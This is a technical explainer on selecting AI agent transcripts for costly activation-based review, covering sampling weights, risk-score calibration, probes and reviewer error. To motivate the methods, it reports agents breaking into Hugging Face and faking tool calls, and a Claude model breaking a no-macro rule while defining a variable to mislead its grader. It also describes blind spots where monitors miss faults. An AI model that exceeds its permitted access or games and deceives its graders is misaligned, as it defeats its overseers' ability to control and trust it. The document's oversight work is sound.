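# Choosing which AI agent transcripts get costly review when risk scores are unreliable

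## The review problem and a worked case

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, choosing each action itself and using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions the agent received, its reasoning where the developer can see it, its tool calls and their outputs. Organisations review transcripts to find out whether an agent misbehaved, for example by cheating on a test or entering a system outside its task. A problem transcript is one that contains the behaviour reviewers are looking for.

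An organisation with many agents cannot read everything they produce. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls full reading impractical for large datasets, and much of the guide concerns "scanners", automatic checks that range from a keyword search to a language model with grading instructions. A scanner can give every transcript a risk score, a number meant to show how likely the transcript is to contain a problem, because each additional transcript takes only a little more computing time. Costly review is harder to scale. The chief example is activation-based review, which examines both the text and the numbers computed inside the model as it produced that text. Each review takes computing time and a specialist's attention, so an organisation can do only a limited number in a week or a quarter, called its review budget.

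Two searches at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrate the proportions involved. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that the company scanned about that many after some of its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. By Anthropic's own account, the first pass looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. Apart from the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, the search found none as severe. The company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, only at this last stage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the other search, in which a model checked every human message from the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts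 as high risk. Until then, a setting had kept that traffic out of every review mechanism, so no selection method could have picked those transcripts.

Anthropic manually reviews only about 50 agent runs a week, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that went through the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's cheap monitoring doesn't cover everything either. According to the same post, the monitors read all of one kind of internal agent traffic, 25% of another, and 0.02% of traffic outside the named categories. An organisation could in principle score every run, but it should check that it actually does.

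### How one investigation chose what to read

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts to work from, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

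OpenAI made the first selection by searching for traces of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This produced about 285 transcripts. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the authors of only three of them among the 285 transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI raised the three to six, so the first check had missed some matches. OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 random messages and concluded that its original search had found only roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

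The second selection was cruder and worked much better. OpenAI pulled every test transcript from the relevant week that contained the message board's address, 1,196 in all. The investigators checked 100 new, randomly chosen messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author, and could not trace one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their agents accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample alone supports little more than "over 95%", because if nearly 5% of the board's messages were untraceable, a sample of 100 would still include at most one of them about one time in twenty.

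Nobody could read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, went through all of them twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour and rating what it found from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model read the top-rated passages and random subsamples, then wrote up the results. The human investigators mostly read passages that these instances had brought up, plus some random ones. The ratings missed some cases. For example, the sweep for faked tool calls found 96 transcripts but missed the faking by the agent that had founded the board. The investigators estimated that the computing cost about $400,000.

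The investigators worked only from text and could not query the main model involved, so the episode is evidence about choosing transcripts but not about how well activation-based review works. The lesson about selection should still apply to other review methods, because a transcript that nobody selects goes unexamined whichever method is used.

### Three aims

Whether a selection is good depends on what the organisation wants from it. Often it wants to find as many problem transcripts as possible, so that it can repair the damage or retrain the model. Success is then the number found, so reviews should go to the transcripts most likely to have problems, with no need to sample the rest of the pool.

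A team may instead want to know how many problem transcripts there are, to compare this month with last month or one model with another. Confirming many problems is not enough for this, because the reviewed transcripts have to represent the unreviewed ones, including those with low scores. Similarly, Dubois and colleagues recommend that analysts testing a scanner that reports only its detections also sample and review the non-detections.

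The organisation may instead have to show that the share of transcripts with problems is below some limit, say 1 in 1,000, before it gives an agent wider access. For this it needs an upper bound, not a precise estimate. The bound has to hold even if the sample happened to contain unusually few problems, and it has to cover the transcripts where problems could go unnoticed. Five hundred clean reviews of the highest-scoring transcripts are reassuring about those 500, but they put no limit on problems in the rest unless the organisation trusts the score, which is in doubt.

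The Hugging Face investigators read top-rated passages to find out what the agents had done, and randomly drawn messages to estimate how much they were missing. They did not develop a general theory of matching the selection to the aim.

### Inclusion probability and weighting

The standard method in survey statistics for estimating a total from an uneven selection requires each transcript's inclusion probability, which is the chance, fixed before selection, that the transcript gets reviewed. If a reviewer opened a transcript on a hunch, its inclusion probability is unknown, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

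Inverse-probability weighting then weights each reviewed transcript by one divided by its inclusion probability. A transcript with a 1 in 4 chance of review counts as four because it represents itself and three others like it that would usually go unreviewed. Survey statisticians call the weighted sum the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

In this example, there are four transcripts and a budget of two reviews. Transcript 1 looks alarming and always gets a review. The second review goes to one of the other three: transcript 2 has a 1/2 chance of getting it, and transcripts 3 and 4 have a 1/4 chance each. Each transcript's weight is the inverse of its chance of review, so the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 4. Transcripts 1 and 3 contain problems, so the true total of problem transcripts is 2.

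| Second review goes to | Chance | Problems found | Weighted estimate | Unweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transcript 3 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 |
| Transcript 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average over many draws | | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

The unweighted estimate takes the share of problems among the two reviewed transcripts and applies it to all four. It is too high on average because the selection favoured an alarming transcript that did contain a problem. The weighted estimate averages exactly 2, the true total, so it is unbiased. But no single draw gives 2; the estimate is 1 three times in four and 5 otherwise. Its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth over repeated samples, is about 1.7, nearly as large as the total. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still far too high when the sample includes a rarely chosen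 transcript that contains a problem.

The method fails when a transcript's inclusion probability is zero. If transcript 3 could never be reviewed, the estimate would be 1 every time, and this perfect agreement between repeated samples would look like precision. Pipelines in which people see only what a monitor has flagged have this defect. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes such pipelines at AI companies, where later filters can also discard transcripts that a monitor flagged. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, so outsiders cannot work out the chance that a bad transcript reaches a person.

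### Calibration and ranking quality

Calibration and ranking quality are separate properties of a risk score. A score is well calibrated if, at every level, it matches the rate of problems that reviewers find. For example, 2% of the transcripts with a score of 2% should turn out to be problems. Ranking quality is how reliably problem transcripts score higher than harmless ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values. A common measure of ranking quality is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn problem transcript scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an ROC-AUC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5. Dubois and colleagues list calibration and ranking quality as separate measures for scanners that report a confidence.

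Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a score. If 0.47% of the transcripts in a pool contain problems, a score that gives every transcript the value 0.47% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which to review first. If another score puts every problem transcript above every harmless one, dividing all its values by a thousand preserves the order but makes the implied problem rates far too low.

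Which errors matter depends on how the organisation uses the scores. Reviewing transcripts from the highest score down requires only the correct order, but treating the claimed rates as a forecast, or dividing the budget according to them, also requires accurate values. Language models that grade transcripts can get either the order or the values wrong, for instance by bunching their scores at a few values.

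### The worked case

An invented organisation has 100,000 transcripts and can give only 500 of them a costly review. It sorts the transcripts into three risk bands by their risk scores. Because the case is invented, we know the true rates. We consider two versions of them, and the organisation doesn't know which one applies. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every costly review gives the correct verdict, although real reviews are sometimes wrong.

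| Risk band | Transcripts | Claimed rate (problems) | True rate in case A (problems) | True rate in case B (problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 0.01% (9) | 0.1% (90) | 0.5% (450) |
| Middle | 9,000 | 2% (180) | 2% (180) | 1% (90) |
| High | 1,000 | 20% (200) | 20% (200) | 5% (50) |
| All | 100,000 | (389) | (470) | (590) |

In case A, the score is accurate for the middle and high bands but off by a factor of ten for the low band. Most of the problems are still where the score predicts, and 200 of the 470 are among the 1,000 transcripts in the high band. Case B is much worse. The score overstates the risk in the high band by a factor of four and understates it in the low band by a factor of fifty, and 450 of the 590 problems are in transcripts rated almost certainly harmless.

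The true rate rises from band to band in both cases, so the score would pass a quick check of band order in either one. If each band counts as a single score value, ROC-AUC is about 0.87 in case A and about 0.57 in case B, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. The high band in case B has the highest rate but is too small to hold many of the problems.

The plainest way to spend the budget is to ignore the scores and draw 500 transcripts at random. Every transcript then has an inclusion probability of 500/100,000, or 0.005, and each problem found counts as 200. On average the reviewers find 2.35 problems in case A and 2.95 in case B, so two or three for 500 reviews. With N transcripts, n reviews and an overall problem rate p, the standard error of the estimated total is

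N × √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives a standard error of about 306 for case A (p = 0.0047) and about 342 for case B (p = 0.0059). All standard errors in this worked case ignore the finite-population correction, which lowers the standard error according to the share of the pool sampled. For this random sample, the correction would lower it by about 0.25%.

Those are large errors for totals of 470 and 590. The estimate can only be a multiple of 200, and it is zero when the reviewers find nothing, which happens about one time in ten in case A and one in twenty in case B. The true totals of the two cases differ by 120, far less than either standard error, so the organisation can't tell from a random sample of this size which case it is in.

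The sample is only slightly better at showing that the number of problem transcripts is below a limit. If all 500 reviews find no problems, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that the pool holds fewer than about 600 problem transcripts, because a pool with 600 would produce such a sample only about one time in twenty. If the reviews find two problems, an ordinary result in case A, the bound rises to about 1,250. But these figures do not depend on the risk score, so they remain valid even if the score is wrong by a factor of fifty.

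## What activation-based review costs and how far its verdicts can be trusted

Instruments that read a model's internals sometimes give wrong verdicts, and a long transcript can take hundreds of times as much work to review as a short one. The worked case was therefore unrealistic in assuming that every costly review gives the correct verdict and that any 500 transcripts fit the budget.

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes, layer by layer, for each token it reads or writes. A small classifier called a probe can examine them with very little computation, so it can run on every transcript and supply the risk score. Other ways of analyzing activations need heavy computing and a specialist's attention for each transcript, so they have to be reserved for the limited number of transcripts selected for costly review.

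| Instrument | What it computes | What it needs | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One score from the activations at one layer | Weights; live activations or a replay | Risk score |
| Language-model reader | A rating or verdict from the text | The text | Risk score or first reading |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A short list of active concepts for each token | Weights and a trained autoencoder; stored activations or a replay | Costly review |
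| Activation-to-text tools | A description, or an answer to a question, for selected tokens | Weights and a second trained model; stored activations or a replay | Costly review |
| Attribution graph | How internal features led to one particular output | Weights and a replacement model; a replay | Costly review |

Anyone with a transcript can ask a language model to read it. The other tools require the weights, the learned numbers that define a model, so only the developer and the outsiders it invites can use them on a closed model. Other outsiders can do this work on open models, and some of the tools are public.

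Storing activations for every run takes a lot of space. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, produces 8,192 numbers per token at each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 100,000-token transcript fill about 1.6 gigabytes, and those for 100,000 such transcripts fill about 160 terabytes. Running the saved text through the same model recovers nearly the same numbers. An organisation can therefore run the probe live, store its scores instead of the activations, and replay only the 500 transcripts it selects. To do this, it must keep the exact model version and the complete text, including reasoning that users never saw.

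### Probes as a risk score

A linear probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the transcript. It flags the transcript if the average exceeds a threshold. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds little computation.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes mostly on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts of up to about a million tokens with a harmful request placed among ordinary code. The disguised attacks in the table are requests that another Gemini model rewrote as stories.

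| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 1.05% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.3% |

No probe design did best on every kind of prompt. The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, so a harmful request of a few dozen words barely changes the score of a million-token prompt. The selected probe instead uses the highest score over any ten consecutive tokens, which solves that problem without any long training examples. Another probe, trained on long prompts, missed only 1.3% of long attacks but cost 22 times as much to train.

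Kramár and colleagues write that their probes match or beat language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But in their main results, the selected probe has a higher overall error (2.64%) than Flash (2.04%) or the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), though the error bars are wide. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an organisation that mainly wants to avoid missed attacks would rank the classifiers differently.

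Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate would mean flagging about 700 harmless transcripts in the worked case's pool of 100,000, more than the 500 reviews the budget allows.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those involving medical advice. The probes used activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B. They were trained on artificial conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, most of them from real sources. Their average ROC-AUC was above 0.91, about the same as medium-sized language models reading the text, and they used roughly a millionth of the compute. That comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is reasonable for live monitoring, where the model produces them anyway, but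 not for a replay, where the model has to process the transcript again.

At a threshold where 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved it. The probe also reacted to single words. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed "emergency".

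The classifiers in both papers identify what a conversation or request is about. Judging whether an agent misbehaved over a long run is a different task, so an organisation that uses a probe for it should expect different error rates.

### Passing some cases to a dearer model

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and a more expensive one on part of it. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the cheap classifier, accept its verdict when its score falls outside two thresholds, and send everything in between to a language model. With Flash as the language model, the selected probe's cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That fraction is best read as a rough order of magnitude, because the paper gives the share of prompts passed on as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the error bars of most settings overlap.

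McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to a language model and averaged its scores with the probe's. This typically matched the ROC-AUC of the language model alone with a third to a half of the compute. For example, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well reading only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as it did reading all of them.

These savings come from trusting the probe at the extremes. A transcript that the probe confidently clears has no chance of reaching the more expensive review. Misses also accumulate from stage to stage. If a probe forwards 43% of problem transcripts and the reviewer recognises 70% of those, the two together find 30%. A lower threshold reduces the probe's misses, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest tolerating false alarms on 20–40% of harmless cases when the next stage is another model. In the worked case, that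 means forwarding at least 20,000 transcripts, which a language model could read but specialists could not.

### Readers of the text, and what text can hide

A language model reviewing a transcript needs to see enough of it. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of business-agent transcripts that end in the same action. The action is allowed in one transcript but breaks a policy in the other because of something earlier, such as a missing approval. GPT-4o-mini detected 9% of the violations when it saw only the final action, and 96% when it also reconstructed the relevant facts from the earlier steps.

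When Cong and colleagues audited a company's marketing agent, each check took a median of 430 milliseconds and cost about $0.0028. At that price, checking a transcript of 100 actions costs 28 cents, and checking 100,000 such transcripts costs $28,000. Longer transcripts can cost far more. The computing bill in the Hugging Face investigation works out to roughly $300 per transcript.

Some evidence of what a model is doing never appears in its transcript, so more careful reading won't find it. In one training task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and defined a variable indicating that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this. But when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translated its activations into text, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the text described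 the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that Claude had recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. In a test of destructive actions during coding, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned in writing that it was being tested.

Nobody can check those percentages against what the model represented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked that the measure moved in the expected direction. For example, it generally fell when they rewrote tests to look more realistic, though some of the differences were within noise. They warn against reading the measure as an absolute rate.

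In the macro case, a careful reader could have found the broken rule by comparing the code with the instructions. The activations added evidence about intent. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states are visible only in activations. Until someone settles that, costly review is most clearly useful when the verdict depends on what the model had recognised or was trying to do. A good text reader may be enough when the question is only whether the agent did something forbidden.

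### Features, descriptions and graphs

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few learned features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. This takes little enough compute that it might scale to large volumes of text. Working out what a feature means is harder, because a person or a language model has to study the passages that activate it most strongly. There may also be no feature for the concept that matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated auditors investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system grading it. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the motive behind those habits.

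Activation-to-text tools skip that interpretation step. An activation oracle is usually a fine-tuned copy of the model being studied that takes activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) comes with published code and trained models. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads activations for up to 2,048 tokens of a transcript, which is about 0.2% of a million-token transcript.

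Oracles are also unreliable in ways that a reviewer may not notice. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle could name another model's secret word only some of the time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) documents fine-tuned oracles that fail to detect particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rewording the question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points, so a team should settle the wording of its questions before it starts reviewing.

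A natural language autoencoder, the tool used in the macro case, works without being asked a question. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The two train together until the reconstruction is good. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so covering 10,000 tokens of a transcript produces about five million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover much more than that.

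The descriptions often contain false claims about the text. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Anthropic reports that in the audit of the deliberately flawed model, auditors without access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with this tool and in under 3% without it.

Attribution graphs are the most laborious of these methods. They replace parts of the model with more interpretable components that approximate them, then trace how these components influence one another and the output for one prompt (*WASD*, 2026). Researchers now estimate these influences from gradients, because altering the components one at a time and measuring the effect takes a lot of computation (*ADAG*, 2026). In *DifFRACT* (2026), computing one graph on a single A100 processor took an average of 23 minutes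 for one image generator and 46 for another. Times for language models may be quite different. Even at 46 minutes each, 500 graphs would take only about 380 processor-hours.

The human work is harder to expand. An attribution graph explains one output, so somebody must choose which step of a long transcript to explain, then sort the graph's features into meaningful groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) both try to automate the grouping. Patel and colleagues had one language model annotate 1,000 graphs and another flag the interesting ones for people. On questions that require an intermediate step, such as identifying a state before naming its capital, their method recovered that step in 97 of 100 prompts. Graphs would take much less work to use if this worked on agent transcripts,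 but short factual prompts are a far easier case.

### Correcting for wrong verdicts

A review is a test with two error rates. Its sensitivity, Se, is the chance that it gives a positive verdict on a problem transcript. Its specificity, Sp, is the chance that it gives a negative verdict on a harmless one. If the true problem rate is p, positive verdicts come from problems that the review catches and from harmless transcripts that it wrongly condemns. The apparent rate q is therefore

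q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1, so problem transcripts must be more likely than harmless ones to get a positive verdict.

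Suppose that reviews in case A have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%. The table applies these assumed values to the whole pool and to each risk band.

| Transcripts | True rate | Apparent rate | Share of positive verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.47% | 1.32% | 25% |
| Low band | 0.1% | 1.07% | 7% |
| Middle band | 2% | 2.38% | 59% |
| High band | 20% | 14.8% | 95% |

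Even with a specificity of 99%, false alarms outnumber real finds three to one because harmless transcripts are so common. The errors also make the bands look more alike than they are. The true rate in the high band is 200 times that in the low band, but the apparent rate is only 14 times as high. An organisation that tested its risk score against uncorrected verdicts would therefore think the score was much worse than it is.

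For the whole pool, the correction gives (0.01324 − 0.01) / 0.69 = 0.0047, the true rate. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Its standard error for n random reviews is that of the apparent rate divided by Se + Sp − 1:

√(q(1 − q)/n) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With 500 reviews and 100,000 transcripts, that comes to about 740 problem transcripts, compared with 306 when every verdict was correct. About one sample in five contains fewer than five positive verdicts, which makes the corrected estimate negative.

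The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If the organisation assumed 99% when the true figure was 98.5%, the estimate would average about 1,190 problem transcripts when there are 470. An error in sensitivity affects this estimate less. Assuming 70% when the true figure is 65% would lower it to about 436.

Checking positive verdicts a second time removes most false alarms and adds little work, since five hundred random reviews produce between six and seven positives on average. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 96% of the positives it confirms are right, but sensitivity falls to 49% because both checks must catch the problem. Independence is doubtful when both reviewers use the same tool, which is a good reason to confirm findings by a different method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

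False negatives matter most when the organisation wants an upper bound on the number of problem transcripts. If 500 random reviews find no problems, the upper bound is about 600 when review catches every problem transcript and about 850 when it catches 70% of them.

### Measuring the errors

The most direct way to measure these errors is to mix in transcripts whose status is known. Staged attacks can be used to estimate sensitivity, and transcripts that several methods have cleared can be used to estimate specificity. Staged attacks may be easier to spot than real problems, which would make the measured sensitivity too high. Harmless transcripts are easy to find, but the correction needs a great many of them. Estimating specificity from 500 would use up a whole review budget, and the remaining uncertainty about specificity would by itself give the estimated number of problem transcripts in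 the pool a standard error of about 640.

Published checks of the new tools are much smaller. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests. That is a false-alarm rate of 4%, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%.

Repeat review is easier to arrange. A second reviewer examines a random subset without seeing the first verdict, and the organisation counts disagreements. When problems are rare, high agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Two independent reviewers with the error rates above would agree on 98% of the pool, even though each misses 30% of the problems and three-quarters of their positive verdicts are wrong. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be only about 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Cong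 and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between their text reader and human annotators, but violations are common in their benchmark, so the figure doesn't apply to a pool like this one. A repeat sample should therefore include many transcripts that first received a positive verdict, with weights to correct for the uneven selection.

Reviewers should not know the risk score either. Someone who knows that a transcript came from the high band may be quicker to see a problem in it, which would make the score look more accurate than it is. Blinding can't remove errors that both reviewers share. If an oracle can't detect some concept, two reviewers who rely on it will both miss that concept and still agree with each other.

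### When transcripts differ in length

The number of reviews is a poor measure of a budget when some transcripts take much longer than others. Suppose the team has 1,000 working hours, and 90% of transcripts take one hour to review while the other 10% take eleven. The average is two hours, so a random sample of 500 would use the whole budget on average. But the total has a standard deviation of about 67 hours, so the team needs a reserve in case the sample includes more long transcripts than expected.

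It is better to give long transcripts a lower but known chance of review, and weight them accordingly, than to leave them out. The formulas for stratified sampling show how much lower that chance should be. Reviewing only short transcripts would double the number of reviews to 1,000, but long ones would have no chance of review, which is dangerous because a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to misbehave. Skipping long transcripts when time runs short is no better, because their chances of review are then unknown.

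The team could also spend the same effort on every transcript by examining only part of each. To measure test awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript. On a test in which the model could blackmail someone, these descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own written statements did, apparently because those statements filled only a small part of a long response.

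A method that samples a fixed number of random tokens per transcript becomes less sensitive as transcripts get longer. If a revealing passage is 500 tokens long, 50 random tokens will hit it at least once in 92% of transcripts of 10,000 tokens, but in only 2.5% of transcripts of a million tokens. Fixing the effort per transcript keeps the budget predictable, but the organisation then has to measure sensitivity and correct for it separately in short and long transcripts.

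## Testing the risk scores before relying on them

An organisation can test its risk score by reviewing a random sample of transcripts from every risk band and comparing the problem rates it finds with the rates the score predicted. These reviews are as costly as any others, so it helps to know in advance which kinds of error to look for and which of them a few hundred reviews could detect.

### How a score goes wrong

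An overconfident score is too extreme, such as 20% where reviewers find 5%, or 0.01% where they find 0.5%. Language models often err this way when they rate their own work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate with each of three methods for producing it. The paper concludes that such numbers are useful for ranking but must be recalibrated before they can be used as probabilities. A monitor that rates another model's transcripts may behave differently, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) calls the evidence on language models' calibration mixed. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured 14 models as graders, but on a general benchmark for judges, not agent transcripts.

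Mohammadi (2026) provides more direct evidence from a simulated customer-support desk built for *trajectory-judge*. A scripted agent handles refunds correctly, and a program inserts a single fault into some of the 400 runs, so we know which runs are faulty. Mohammadi measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when verdicts are grouped by confidence and each group is weighted by its size. The error was 3.3 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model told to check every step, and 25.3 points for the same model when it saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Three-quarters of the runs contained a fault, so these values would not hold in ordinary traffic.

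Expected calibration error is also a poor guide when problems are rare. In case B, the score predicts nine problems in a band that contains 450, yet its expected calibration error is only about 0.7 percentage points, because 0.01% and 0.5% differ by only 0.49 points. Dividing the observed rate by the predicted rate in each band is more informative, since it shows that the low band's predicted rate is too low by a factor of fifty.

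Many scores are also too coarse, which the organisation can check by counting the distinct values before reviewing any transcripts. Mohammadi's judges used between 2 and 11 distinct confidence values, and one of them gave 0.90 for 89% of its verdicts. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) rate suspicion in whole numbers from 1 to 10, and an unreadable answer counts as 5. With ten possible scores and 100,000 transcripts, an average of 10,000 transcripts share each score, so a cut-off at the top 500 will probably fall inside a tied group. The organisation should then choose at random among the tied transcripts. It should also record failed scores separately, because a 5 that means "no answer" doesn't measure risk.

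Scores can change even when the agent stays the same. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its decisions matched the originals on only 289 of the 400 runs. Its false alarms on the same 100 fault-free runs fell from 33 to 23.

A change of task can do more damage. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes that predict whether an agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Gao set the thresholds to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but on different tasks from the same benchmark the rates were 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for a version that also used the text. Gao calculated that if the two sets of tasks were alike, a rate as high as the main probe's would occur less than 0.2% of the time. A new agent is also a reason to retest, because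 a grader's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026).

A shift in the distribution of scores is a warning of drift that is easy to check for. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a new audit when this warning appears, but advises against treating the absence of a warning as proof that the old results still hold, because a detector can miss subtle changes.

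A risk score's most dangerous flaw is being unable to detect a whole class of problems. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types leave the agent's final reply unchanged, such as issuing a refund without the required eligibility check. The reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free versions of the same runs equally often, so it had detected nothing. The judge that checked every step caught all of these faults but missed most of the invented promises that the program added to the reply. It caught one wording in all eight attempts, but caught the other three wordings only once in 42 attempts.

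An organisation can look for blind spots in the risk scores by inserting known faults into clean transcripts and comparing the scores before and after. This needs no costly review, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to insert. The organisation will discover other blind spots only when reviewers find problems in low-scoring transcripts.

### The test procedure

The organisation first records the scorer's model, prompt and software version, then scores every transcript once and keeps those scores for the whole test. Rescoring would move some transcripts between bands. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two runs of one language-model scanner on the same transcripts had a weighted kappa of 0.74, which is good agreement but far from identical scores.

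The score should also apply to the whole transcript. If a monitor scores each step and raises an alarm when any score exceeds a threshold, a 5% false-alarm rate per step becomes 40% for a transcript with ten independent steps, as Gao shows.

Next, the organisation draws a random sample from every band, including the lowest, and records each transcript's probability of being selected. Reviewers receive the transcripts in mixed order, without the scores or the scanner's explanations. Their verdicts must be very accurate, because false alarms easily outnumber real finds when problems are rare. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) used a language model to judge whether agents had succeeded. The model agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, which would not be enough in the worked case.

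The organisation then compares the predicted problem rate in each band with the rate found in review, and calculates ROC-AUC with inverse-probability weighting. It should also estimate the share of all problems that are in the 500 highest-scoring transcripts, the ones it would review if it went in score order. If the scores can't separate transcripts with problems from those without within the high band, the top 500 contain about 100 of the 470 problems in case A (21%) and about 25 of the 590 in case B (4%).

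ROC-AUC can be high even when that share is very low, because it averages over all pairs of transcripts and the top 500 are only 0.5% of the pool. One of Gao's probes had an ROC-AUC of 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions. The ROC-AUC counts each attempt separately, while the 38 cases group up to ten attempts at the same task. They also fell slightly short of the 40 positive cases Gao had required in advance. Gao's probes did much better in two other settings, where versions combined with text features caught 64% and 72% at the same kind of threshold.

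### Verification bias

Testing the score against verdicts that reviewers have already given adds no cost, but it will overlook the problems the score missed if reviewers saw only high-scoring transcripts. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because doctors usually verify a positive screening result but seldom a negative one.

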